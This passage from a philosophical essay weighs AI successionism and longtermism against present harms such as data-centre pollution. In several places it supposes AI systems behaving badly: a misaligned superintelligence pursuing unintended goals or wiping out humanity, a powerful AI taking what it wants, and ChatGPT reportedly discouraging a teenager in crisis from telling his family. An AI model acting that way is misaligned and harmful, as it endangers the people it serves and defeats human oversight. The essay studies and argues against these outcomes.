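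In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher makes the milder argument that creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because of what he calls the collective afterlife, the human-like lives that go on after we die. A cancer researcher works partly for patients who haven't been born yet, and her work would seem much less worthwhile if nobody came after her. Artificial offspring could give people like her somebody to work for. This argument supports having artificial heirs in addition to human ones, but not in place of them.

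### Four conditions

Succession would have the value successionists hope for only if the successors are conscious, have lives that go well, hold good values and last a long time. Any one of these conditions could fail even if the other three held.

Shiller's case for artificial consciousness is that neurons control what we do and that artificial parts can already copy some of their functions. If a machine acted as we do because of similar processes inside it, we should expect it to have similar experiences. Some theories of consciousness imply otherwise, because they tie experience to living tissue or to the physical structure of the brain. What a chatbot says about its own experience is weak evidence, since it has learned from billions of sentences in which humans describe their feelings. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to think that we may never know whether machines are conscious.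 If the successors weren't conscious, they could build a magnificent civilisation with nobody to enjoy it, which Bostrom has called a Disneyland without children.

Conscious successors might still suffer if their makers built them to work and never checked how the work felt to them. Happy successors might have bad values and torment other minds or wipe out any life they met. A kind, happy civilisation that destroyed itself after 300 years would also leave the cosmic future empty.

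Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chances are as follows.

| Condition | Chance, if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| The successors are conscious | 50% | 50% |
| Their lives go well | 60% | 30% |
| Their values are good | 40% | 12% |
| They last | 25% | 3% |

None of these numbers is especially gloomy, but together they remove 97% of the expected value.

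The successionist's argument easily survives a reduction to 3%. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for digital minds across the Milky Way is 10⁴⁵ lives, and 3% of that is 3 × 10⁴³. Even if each of the four conditions had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected number would be 10³³, which is 10¹⁷ times the 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom expects from humans who stay on Earth. But the chance of success would then be one in a trillion, and anyone who relied on it would have to defend fanaticism, which they wouldn't have to do at 3%.

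A larger prize can't make a zero or negative expected value positive, though. The table gives failure a value of zero, but a future full of suffering would be worse than an empty one. Suppose, using only the first two conditions, that conscious successors have a 60% chance of good lives, a 20% chance of bad ones and a 20% chance of roughly neutral ones. If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, the expected value is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2), or a fifth of the prize. If it is three times as bad, the expected value is 0.5 × (0.6 − 3 × 0.2), which is zero however large the prize is.

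If people stayed in charge, they could still settle the galaxy and fill it with happy digital minds, and they could first take a few centuries to find out whether such minds are conscious. If that path had a 10% chance of leading to the same great future, it would be better than the 3% chance in the table, however valuable that future was. The future's value favours succession only if humans would never allow one as valuable. Richard Sutton seems to have something like this in mind. Asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if we really were "holding the universe back", according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), but nobody has shown that we are.

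### Why a successionist needs alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Samuel writes in Vox that successionists consider it wrong to align AI systems with human values. Successionists might fairly object to making a conscious being serve people forever. But a successionist who wants a universe full of bliss also has a goal, which won't be achieved unless the AI shares it.

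Training can leave a system with goals that nobody chose. For example, a powerful AI whose goal was to win as many simulated chess games as possible might cover the galaxy in computers, none of which felt anything. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, concluded that a misaligned superintelligence will not aim at anybody's wellbeing, human or artificial. On this view, anyone who wants AI successors to flourish has to solve the alignment problem first.

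Another commenter replied that an AI with the goal of maximising its own wellbeing might do that very well, even if it also wiped out humanity. It might, but someone would first have to give it that goal and a correct understanding of wellbeing, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The AI could just as easily learn to maximise a number that its makers had labelled "wellbeing".

Some accelerationists avoid the question by trusting evolution. Guillaume Verdon has said that we should follow "the will of the universe", and others argue that greater intelligence will win in the end. But outlasting competitors is poor evidence of value, since bacteria have outlasted nearly everything else on Earth and few people think the planet would be better with only bacteria on it.

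The successionist also has more reason than most people to go slowly, because if a badly aligned AI killed everyone, they would lose the AI future they hope for as well as the human future.

### Which side are you on?

Samuel's own reply to the successionists is that value is "always value to someone" and doesn't come from a cosmic vantage point. Samuel adds that humans are valuable to humans.

A successionist can accept part of this argument and reply that a conscious AI would be someone, so its happiness would be valuable to it. But when the decision is made, no such AI exists, or at least none has a settled claim to the future. The people deciding are all human, and they would be giving up something they value for beings who will miss nothing if nobody creates them. The argument gets weaker once the successors exist, because the AI systems could then give a second answer to "valuable to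 whom?", which is that they are valuable to themselves.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice". In his summary of the lecture, in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that philosophers who compare this partiality to racism make "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". The universe has no opinion about us, but somebody who says that humans are unimportant on a cosmic scale seems to imagine it as a judge that has found us unimportant. If nothing matters to the universe, it can't be a mistake for us to matter to ourselves.

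Williams also appealed to what people do. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a teaching outline, mentions his example of a human trapped in a burning building. A rescuer who hears that a human is inside doesn't ask how intelligent the person is or how much happiness they can expect.

Williams then imagined fair-minded, well-informed aliens who had concluded that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Many successionists hope for much the same, with AI in the aliens' place. Williams thought only one question would be left to ask, which Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes: "Which side are you on?" He added that the hope of improving ourselves can lie "dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred". A person who wants to justify everything about humanity's hold on the world will probably find that some of it can't be justified, and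 may come to despise what is left.

A racist can also ask which side you are on. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, discusses this objection, from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, and the objection that species membership is arbitrary. Williams answered that racists rarely offer skin colour by itself as a reason. They invent false stories about intelligence or danger, whereas people openly give "It's a human being" as a reason and see no need to support it. This difference is real, but it can't settle the matter, because someone could be honest about a prejudice and still be wrong.

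Loyalty has limits in any case. Parents are allowed to pay for their own daughter's education before a stranger's, but not to poison the stranger's child to get their daughter a place at school. In the same way, loyalty might permit humans to keep the world for themselves and decline to create successors, but it wouldn't permit them to torture conscious machines.

If humans may favour their own kind, as Williams argues, AI systems presumably may too. A much more powerful AI would then have both the means and the permission to take what it wanted, so someone who agrees with Williams has a strong reason to avoid creating such a rival.

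### Minds that may never exist

The person-affecting view, which counts only those who exist or will exist whatever we choose, gives a simpler reason for refusing to step aside. Handing the world to a trillion happy successors would harm the people who wanted to keep it and would benefit nobody whose interests counted when the choice was made. On this view, Shiller's plan fails, as does any argument that appeals to 10⁴⁵ digital lives.

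The plain version of this view implies that creating successors who would live in agony is no worse than not creating them, since they wouldn't otherwise exist. Almost everyone finds that absurd, so defenders usually add that creating a miserable life is bad even though creating a happy one isn't good. Most people share this intuition, but philosophers have found it hard to explain why happiness and misery should differ.

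The view also has trouble with climate change. A large change in energy policy affects when people meet and have children, so within a few generations it changes who is alive. People who suffer from the heat in 2200 would not have existed if we had cut emissions. If their lives are worth living, someone who holds the plain person-affecting view can't say that we made things worse for them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it is why Shiller thinks that people who care about the future climate should also care about making future minds happier.

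Most of the 22,900 deaths in Bressler's model probably still count in full on the person-affecting view, because the model includes deaths only up to 2100 and heat mostly kills old people. A woman who dies in a heatwave in 2095 at the age of 75, for example, was born in 2020 and is already alive. The view therefore keeps most of the present harm in the comparison and removes nearly all of the cosmic future, so someone who holds it has little reason to accept the dismissal argument.

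The view doesn't rule out succession permanently, however. Once AI minds exist and can be better or worse off, it gives their interests weight, and people couldn't delete them on the grounds that nobody had to create them. A company that created a billion conscious systems without asking anyone would change what everyone else owed them. This is a reason to be careful about creating such minds.

### Hendrycks against the utilitarians

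Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacks total utilitarianism in *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026). Total utilitarianism combines the total view with the rule that people should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Hendrycks thinks the theory is common among people who build AI and could get everyone killed. If machines can turn a watt of electricity into more pleasure than a human can, a utilitarian should give the machines all the electricity. He worries that somebody will build a "utility monster", a creature that enjoys everything more than we do. Philosophers have long used this imaginary creature to make utilitarianism look absurd.

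Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, who renamed the utility monster a "super-beneficiary" and discussed a compromise that gives such minds 99.99% of resources and leaves humans 0.01%. In Hendrycks's words, the AIs would get the cosmos and humans would "live in a terrarium". Most people would do very well under this compromise if somebody could enforce it. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the Milky Way could support 10³⁶ biological human lives, so 0.01% of it could support 10³², compared with the 10¹⁶ that Bostrom expects on Earth.

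Hendrycks has a better point about what happens when a compromise isn't available. Suppose that protecting those 10³² human lives slightly lowers the chance of 10⁴⁵ equally good digital ones. The two losses are equal when the chance falls by

10³² ÷ 10⁴⁵ = 10⁻¹³,

or one in ten trillion. For any larger fall, a strict total utilitarian would have to let humanity die out. No real decision comes with probabilities that precise, so in practice a person who reasoned like this could justify almost any risk to humans by saying that it helped the machines a little.

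It is much less clear whether many people in AI reason like this. Hendrycks cites the personal impressions of the researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that one AI professional in ten would accept human extinction because they expect machines to be morally better than us, and that another one in twenty would accept it because they expect machines to be fitter for survival. Hendrycks also lists senior people at AI companies with links to effective altruism, in some cases through a spouse or former housemate. These links show that the movement has influence, but they are very weak evidence that any of these people would choose machines over humans, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none would.

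Readers in the forum discussion objected that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively, and that a utilitarian may doubt machines will be conscious or happy. One complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, though slave owners disliked its conclusions too.

### Caring by connection

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, offers an alternative to utilitarianism. An agent should add up everybody's wellbeing after multiplying each person's by how closely that person is connected to the agent:

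S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ.

Here w is a person's wellbeing and c is their connectedness. An egoist sets c to 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it to 1 for every conscious being. Hendrycks thinks the right setting lies in between. He points out that a utilitarian AI would let any other system replace it if that system produced slightly more wellbeing.

To measure connectedness, he treats a person or an AI as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories and skills. The carriers of each piece share the credit for it. For example, a woman's identity might consist of 100 equal pieces: 50 private memories, 30 memories shared with one close friend, and 20 pieces of general knowledge that all 8.2 billion people have. In her own calculation, she gets a weight of about 0.65 (the 50, plus half of the 30), her friend gets about 0.15, and everyone else on Earth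 shares the remaining 0.20.

This gives her a good reason to refuse to hand the world over to machines she has never met, but also a reason to ignore strangers. In her calculation, the 22,900 people the data centres might kill have a combined weight of about 0.0000006, so her friend counts roughly 270,000 times as much as all of them together. A commenter in the forum discussion found a similar result in the paper itself, where a family dog has about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The same commenter suspected that Eigenism would permit sexism and racism, since people often have more in common with their own sex or race, but noted that Hendrycks denies this for racism.

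Eigenism isn't a very secure defence against succession either. AI systems have learned from human text, so they carry much of our general knowledge. If a trillion of them joined the 8.2 billion people who share the woman's 20 common pieces, the AIs and people would all share the credit, and more than 99% of her concern for strangers would go to machines. Hendrycks says better formulas may exist, and he may well find one that avoids these results. His proposal for AI systems is more attractive. He wants them to build long, distinctive histories with particular people, so that an AI would lose part of itself if those people came to harm. But people without such a relationship would have little protection.

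### Remaining human, and Carlsmith's middle way

Pope Leo XIV addressed these questions in his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. In a passage Samuel quotes, he writes that AI threatens human dignity with new forms of dehumanisation and that we have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel reads this as typical of people who would use technology to cure disease but not for the augmentation of the species that transhumanists want, let alone to create the successors that posthumanists hope for.

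Catholic teaching holds that every person has the same dignity whatever their abilities, so an AI successor's greater intelligence or happiness can't outweigh it. A believer can reject succession on this basis without estimating any probabilities. The same principle forbids treating a sick child as too small a part of the total to matter. The argument is less persuasive to people who don't share the Catholic view of where dignity comes from.

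Samuel thinks the Pope's response is insufficient, because humans have always changed. Farming changed our diet, which changed the shape of our jaws. She quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the older idea of a fixed human nature "the naive version of humanism". Tatiana Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) sides with Williams against transhumanists who see nothing special in being human. Still, it is hard to say when a series of small changes, each of which people wanted, would produce a being that is no longer one of us.

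Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the usual debate hides the question of who would benefit. Many technologists who reject AI succession still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. For a person who doesn't want to upload her mind, or can't afford to, it might make little difference whether the new rulers are AIs or transformed billionaires.

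Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, takes a middle position. *Joe Carlsmith*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, presents his view that the successor should be a wiser civilisation. AI would help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and find out what is good, rather than replace them. That civilisation might eventually decide to create vast numbers of digital minds or to change humans a great deal, but it would know far more than we do when it chose.

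Even someone who is nearly sure that AI should inherit the universe would lose little by waiting to check. If a good future lasts a billion years, a thousand years of careful thought uses up one millionth of it. In that time, people might learn whether machines can be conscious, which is the first line of the table. Raising that chance alone from 50% to 51% would increase the expected value of succession by 2%, which is 20,000 times the loss from waiting.

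Keeping the choice open for that long is difficult. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence, benevolent if we are lucky, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could stop it now, and he feared extinction more. People in such a future might be comfortable, and even happier than we are. But on Pettit's account of freedom, they would be like the slave with the kind master. They could not take power back, whereas Carlsmith's civilisation could still decide whether to hand it over.

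### If succession would be good

Even if the successionists are right that conscious, happy, decent machines will one day make better use of the galaxy than we could, it still matters how people live until then. If each couple had only one child from now on, about eight billion more people would be born before the last human died. They would breathe the air around data centres and talk to chatbots, as people do now. An impartial successionist has to give their suffering the same weight as a machine's.

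Shiller's argument applies only when our losses are comparatively small, so he can't dismiss losses to present people without giving up that premise. He also uses global warming as his example of a wrong to future generations. On his principles, a company that heats the planet for its own profit acts wrongly. To defend itself by appealing to the future happiness of AI successors, the company would have to show that its emissions helped to bring them about, and did so better than clean power would have.

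Some of today's harms are also evidence about what AI successors might be like. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to direct people in crisis to help, but by the Raines' account, ChatGPT discouraged their son from letting his family find out he was in crisis. If that is what happened, the company failed to get its values into a system that could only talk. Successionists who hope to pass good values on to AIs that would rule the galaxy should find that alarming and want to know exactly what went wrong.

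## May people be harmed now for a greater good later?

A donor who gives $100 to AI safety instead of mosquito nets may leave a child unprotected from malaria. A company that runs unfiltered gas turbines beside a neighbourhood may give a child an asthma attack. Most people would judge the company more harshly, even if the donor's choice led to more deaths, because the donor only fails to help while the company causes the illness.

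Longtermists such as Greaves and MacAskill mostly address donors and people choosing a career. If they are right, people should devote far more of their spare money and effort to the far future, but it doesn't follow that people may harm others to benefit it. For example, a man may buy a telescope with savings that could have paid for a stranger's operation, but he may not steal the stranger's savings to buy it.

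### Doing harm and failing to help

The doctrine of doing and allowing harm holds that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) defends the doctrine and applies it to harms that reach far into the future. The doctrine doesn't make allowing harm trivial, so a donor still has a strong reason to buy the nets.

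One difficulty is that almost everything we do eventually harms somebody. A driver who stops for a pedestrian, for example, may bring about the birth of a future tyrant. If the tyrant's crimes counted as harm done by the driver, even ordinary acts would risk doing grave harm. The obvious remedy is to count only harms that a person could foresee. This would exclude the tyrant's crimes but still hold a turbine operator responsible for the effects of nitrogen oxides on people's lungs, which are well known.

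Leading longtermists say they accept limits of this kind. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major funder of longtermist projects, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. MacAskill, who had been an unpaid adviser to FTX's charitable fund, wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) that effective altruists should "strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". He also wrote that he was "probably wrong" to have considered worries about people misusing the movement's ideas speculative.

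Two years before the fraud collapsed, Ord had told readers of *The Precipice* to act with integrity, however much was at stake. After the collapse, he gave 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, a practical reason for restraint. Someone who pursues a slightly wrong or incomplete goal to the limit will usually end up doing serious harm. For example, a charity that cared only about the number of lives it saved would cheat its own staff whenever doing so saved one more life.

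### When the stakes are high enough

A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting the visitor's organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, even though four more people would survive. The usual explanation is that the visitor's rights are a side constraint on what the surgeon may do.

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill argued that moral constraints, such as the one against harming people, matter less as the stakes rise. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*: when a great deal of value is at stake, constraints and personal interests tend to be insignificant in comparison, so people should do whatever is best. Most people accept something like this principle, and few agree with Kant that you may not lie even to save a friend's life.

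Greaves and MacAskill make a much weaker claim in the 2021 version of their paper. They argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and "there are no serious side-constraints". They allow that torture, for instance, might always be wrong. Giving money and choosing a career meet these conditions, but the argument doesn't permit pollution that poisons the neighbours, because that doesn't meet them.

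In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill say they don't think their view could justify atrocities, such as the guillotine if the French Revolution turned out well in the long run. They argue that moral constraints against atrocities may be absolute or close to it, and that in almost every case people could achieve a similar amount of long-term good without breaking them. In the French case, they write, "Liberal democracy could have been achieved in France without the Reign of Terror."

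Other defenders go further. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that on moderate versions of rights-based ethics, even the most serious constraints give way when enough is at stake. Suppose it is wrong to kill one person unless this saves a million. To justify a year's 22,900 deaths, the 60 planned data centres would then have to save 22.9 billion people. If 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead, they would save that many on average by raising the chance of a good future by 2.3 in a million. If 10⁵² lives lie ahead, they would need to raise it by only 2.3 in 10⁴², an increase so small that the constraint would protect nobody.

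This calculation treats a minute chance of saving billions as equivalent to saving them. But the cases that persuade people to accept a threshold involve a danger that is close to certain and that everyone can see. For example, an air force might shoot down a hijacked airliner that is seconds from a full stadium. If the threshold counted only likely gains, the constraint against harming people would still apply to the data centres.

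There is also good reason to distrust people who say the stakes are high enough to justify harming people now. Greaves and MacAskill, discussing how little we know about the far future, suggest that a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages might have backed attempts to spread Christianity, "perhaps by violence". An inquisitor who thought heresy led to eternal torment believed the stakes were infinite, and therefore higher than any a data-centre owner can claim.

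Pollution differs from the surgeon's case, because the surgeon needs the visitor's organs, but xAI didn't need anybody to breathe its exhaust. Many philosophers who would stop the surgeon accept harm as a side effect when the good is large enough. They would let a bystander divert a runaway train away from five people and towards one. The owner of a data centre has a weaker claim to this defence, because the five people will certainly die if the bystander does nothing, and there is no empty track. A company with a dirty turbine can usually avoid the harm by buying a filter.

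### Jones and the World Cup

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objected to adding up small benefits to many people and weighing the total against one person's grave loss. In his example, Jones is stuck under electrical equipment at a television station and getting painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. Most people think we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching. Yet if each viewer's enjoyment is worth a ten-millionth of Jones's pain, the total enjoyment of a hundred million viewers is worth ten times his pain.

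A well-known argument suggests that we can't avoid this kind of addition. It would be better to spare a large crowd from pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones. It would be better still to spare a much larger crowd from slightly milder pain again. After enough steps, an enormous crowd is being spared only the annoyance of missing a football match. If each outcome is better than the one before, sparing that crowd the annoyance is better than sparing Jones his pain.

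Mogensen accepts this reasoning about which outcome is better, but not about what we ought to do. We may be required to choose A over B and B over C without being required to choose A over C, as some train cases show. Suppose a train is about to kill five people. You ought to divert it towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let the five die. You ought to let the five die rather than push that person in front of the train, which would stop it but leave them with a life barely worth living. But if you can only divert the train at that person or push them, you needn't divert it, because pushing leaves them alive. So it might be right to rescue Jones even if it would be better for the match to go on, in which case the Stakes Principle is false.

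This objection may not protect people who are harmed now, because a future life matters more than watching a football match, and Scanlon's followers generally let us add up losses that are similar in size. The objection applies more directly if we look at each person's prospects. A chance of 2.3 in a trillion is a trivial benefit to each person, however many people receive it.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a voter, and somebody deciding whether to cut their carbon emissions can each make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet in at least some such cases people clearly ought to act. They concede in a note that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, as their donor may have to do.

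The carbon example creates a problem for critics of the data centres too. Spread over 8.2 billion people, 22,900 deaths amount to a risk of less than three in a million per person, about the same as driving 1,400 miles. Anyone who refuses to add up tiny risks has to ignore those deaths as well. The objection is much stronger for a family living next to the turbines, who breathe a large share of the pollution.

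Some adding up of benefits and harms across people seems unavoidable. An ambulance service with one helicopter should send it to five casualties rather than one, and a society that refused to weigh a single death against millions of convenient journeys would have to ban cars. Karri Heikkinen finds that strong longtermism conflicts with views that restrict such adding up, and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against those views than to accommodate them.

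### Consent and compensation

A surgeon may cut someone open because the patient has agreed and expects to benefit. The people living near the turbines in Memphis and Southaven never agreed to the exhaust, and most of the benefit goes to customers and shareholders elsewhere.

Economists sometimes use a lenient test, on which a project is worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. At that price, a year's emissions from the 60 planned sites would do

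101,500,000 × $190 ≈ $19 billion

of damage. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent and Meta together made more than that in an average month of 2025, so they could probably afford to pay. But if they don't, the fact that they could is no use to a farmer whose crops have failed. And money can't compensate someone who has died in a heatwave, even if anybody could work out whose emissions were responsible. The closest thing to fair compensation is to spend the money in advance, on clean power, filters and cooling for people in hot countries.

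The cosmic future makes the problem worse. If a child's asthma helps to bring about a happy mind a million years from now, that mind can never compensate the child for the sacrifice.

### Bostrom's operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) offers an argument for taking risks that avoids this difficulty by considering only people alive today. He asks how much danger from superintelligent AI they should accept for their own sake.

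Critics often compare building such an AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will follow within decades. An AI that followed our wishes might cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 now. Let x be the chance that the AI kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

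(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

That result depends heavily on how many years of life the AI would add. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also counts a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, but Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

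The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while research makes AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying now, m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research cuts the risk from AI. His equations imply that people should wait until that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

He sets m₀ at one in 40 and m₁ at one in 1,400. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, and people would accept a 19% chance that everybody dies, or about 1.5 billion deaths on average. They would wait about nine years for the risk to fall to that level from 50%, and only eight months from 20%.

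The waits are short partly because the model simplifies by assuming that one in 40 people dies each year. That would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. The model has the right average lifespan but makes people die too early, which exaggerates the deaths during a short delay. With the real death rate, about 0.76% a year, people should wait until the risk falls to 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes about 11 years instead of eight months, or slightly less after accounting for the aging of today's population.

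In Bostrom's later, more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly until the AI exists and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, because researchers will learn most from the real system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into military programmes or creating a totalitarian system to enforce the ban. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A reply in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong defends counting only existing people, but only as one part of a fuller moral view, not as the correct view.

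An early launch would also benefit some people much more than others. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. Roughly one in ten 85-year-olds dies within a year, so under his formula, an 85-year-old who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch once the risk fell below about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the AI is supposed to provide, so they would gain no safety this year from a launch and should wait as long as the research is making progress.

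### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% risk of killing you and your family. You would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI was about to release GPT-5 without asking the eight billion people it might endanger. (OpenAI released it the next day, and no catastrophe followed. That is what one would expect whether the risk was one in ten or one in a billion.)

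In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". A few people would be consenting on everyone's behalf, whereas a patient consents only to their own operation.

Proper consent is hard to define. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, which Häggström admits would amount to a blanket ban. He asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which voters are well informed and AI risk is a central issue. No such vote is expected. Even if one took place, a majority can't consent for the people it outvotes, and children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't take part. A vote would still give the decision far more legitimacy than a company's board could.

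Bostrom's defenders can reply that delay also imposes a risk without consent. A dying woman of 80 never agreed to wait 11 years for a cure. But a developer who waits only fails to save her, while one who launches a lethal AI kills her and everyone else. The difference is smaller if a government bans the research, since it is preventing other people from attempting a rescue.

The danger also depends on how often people would have to take the risk. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was willing to accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continuing to develop AI. If companies accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

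### Could we have the good without the harm?

Greaves and MacAskill's remark about the Reign of Terror suggests a test that doesn't require settling how much the future is worth. A greater good excuses a harm only if the good can't be achieved without that harm. An alternative that is ruinously expensive or slow wouldn't count, so the result depends on how much money and time the alternatives would take.

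Catalytic pollution controls for a 25-megawatt gas turbine cost roughly a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, according to a 1999 analysis for the US Department of Energy. Prices have about doubled since then, so half a cent is a cautious figure for today. At that rate, the controls for a data centre that used a gigawatt all year would cost about $44 million, or around a tenth of one per cent of the $40 billion or more that such a site costs to build.

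Delay is a more serious objection, especially for someone who accepts Bostrom's 2026 argument. Suppose that fitting the equipment holds up a site for six months, that the site has 1% of the computing power used for AI research, and that progress is proportional to computing power. Superintelligence would then arrive almost two days later, and about 310,000 people die in that time. But the delay would also allow more safety research. If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, each day of research saves about 470,000 lives on average, more than the 170,000 people who die each day. If the risk is 5%, delay loses more lives than it saves. The company can avoid the dilemma by ordering the catalysts together with the turbines, so the harm fails the test unless nobody can supply them in time.

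The losses from limiting domestic surveillance are harder to estimate, but the United States has some relevant experience. After Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a government watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reviewed the programme and reported in 2014 that it could not find a single case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, which cost $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have.

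This shows that officials can believe a programme is necessary when it isn't. It doesn't prove that mass surveillance will always be useless, because AI might get more out of such records than analysts could. Requiring a judge's approval needn't cause a dangerous delay, because American law on foreign intelligence already lets the government start surveillance in an emergency and apply to the court within seven days. In the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance. If so, a ban wouldn't have stopped it from doing anything it wanted to do.

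The far future gives little reason to drop these limits. Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* argues that the existential risks so far have come mainly from state militaries and large companies, and that prevention should focus on them. Inspectors could monitor a few hundred laboratories and data centres without reading everybody's messages. Prevention would require mass surveillance only against something like Bostrom's black ball, a weapon that anyone could make at home.

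Chatbot companies have been quick to introduce protections for children. In late 2025, Character.AI gave itself less than four weeks to end open-ended chats for under-18s. OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued.

The main drawback is the effect on other users. Software that guesses people's ages makes mistakes, and if it wrongly treated 5% of 720 million adults as children, 36 million people would have to prove their age or lose some features. Asking for identity documents creates another store of private data. Some teenagers would also lose a companion they valued, perhaps the only one they felt able to talk to. A company can reduce these effects by restricting only the risky features, such as romantic role-play, and keeping homework help available.

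If an AI company argues that it needs income from teenagers to pay for research toward a better future, it can charge its adult customers a little more instead. Character.AI, for example, said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users.

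## Does concern for the far future draw attention away from present harms?

Cleaning a turbine's exhaust costs little, and chatbot companies introduced protections for children within weeks once they tried. Yet companies and governments did not take such measures until people had already been harmed. Many critics blame talk about the far future for the delay. They argue that when legislators spend time on superintelligence, they have less time for problems such as nitrogen oxide pollution.

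Critics who say that concern for the far future draws attention away from present harms usually add that longtermist ideas are false and that they serve the AI industry. Each of these three charges needs its own evidence, though critics present them as if they must all be true or all be false. A true warning about AI can still benefit the company that gives it, and a false one can lead to inspections that the industry doesn't want.

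### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the broadest version of the complaint in a 2024 paper. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are overlapping hopes that technology will take people beyond human limits, produce superhuman AI and spread minds through space. Rationalism here means the online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason.

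According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres trace all seven TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They say its prejudices survive among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do nearly any mental task as well as a person. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute Gebru founded, accuses the same people of using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

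An idea's origins don't refute it. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical method of correlation, which epidemiologists use to measure the harm from air pollution. The history is more useful as a hint about where to look for bias. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary gives the example of a longtermist who argued that saving lives in rich countries matters substantially more for humanity's future because people there are generally more innovative and productive. The argument comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which adds the condition that other things are equal. Many of the people killed by a data centre's carbon dioxide will live in hot, poor countries. Somebody who accepted the argument would give their deaths less weight than deaths in Memphis, and that would be a fault in the theory.

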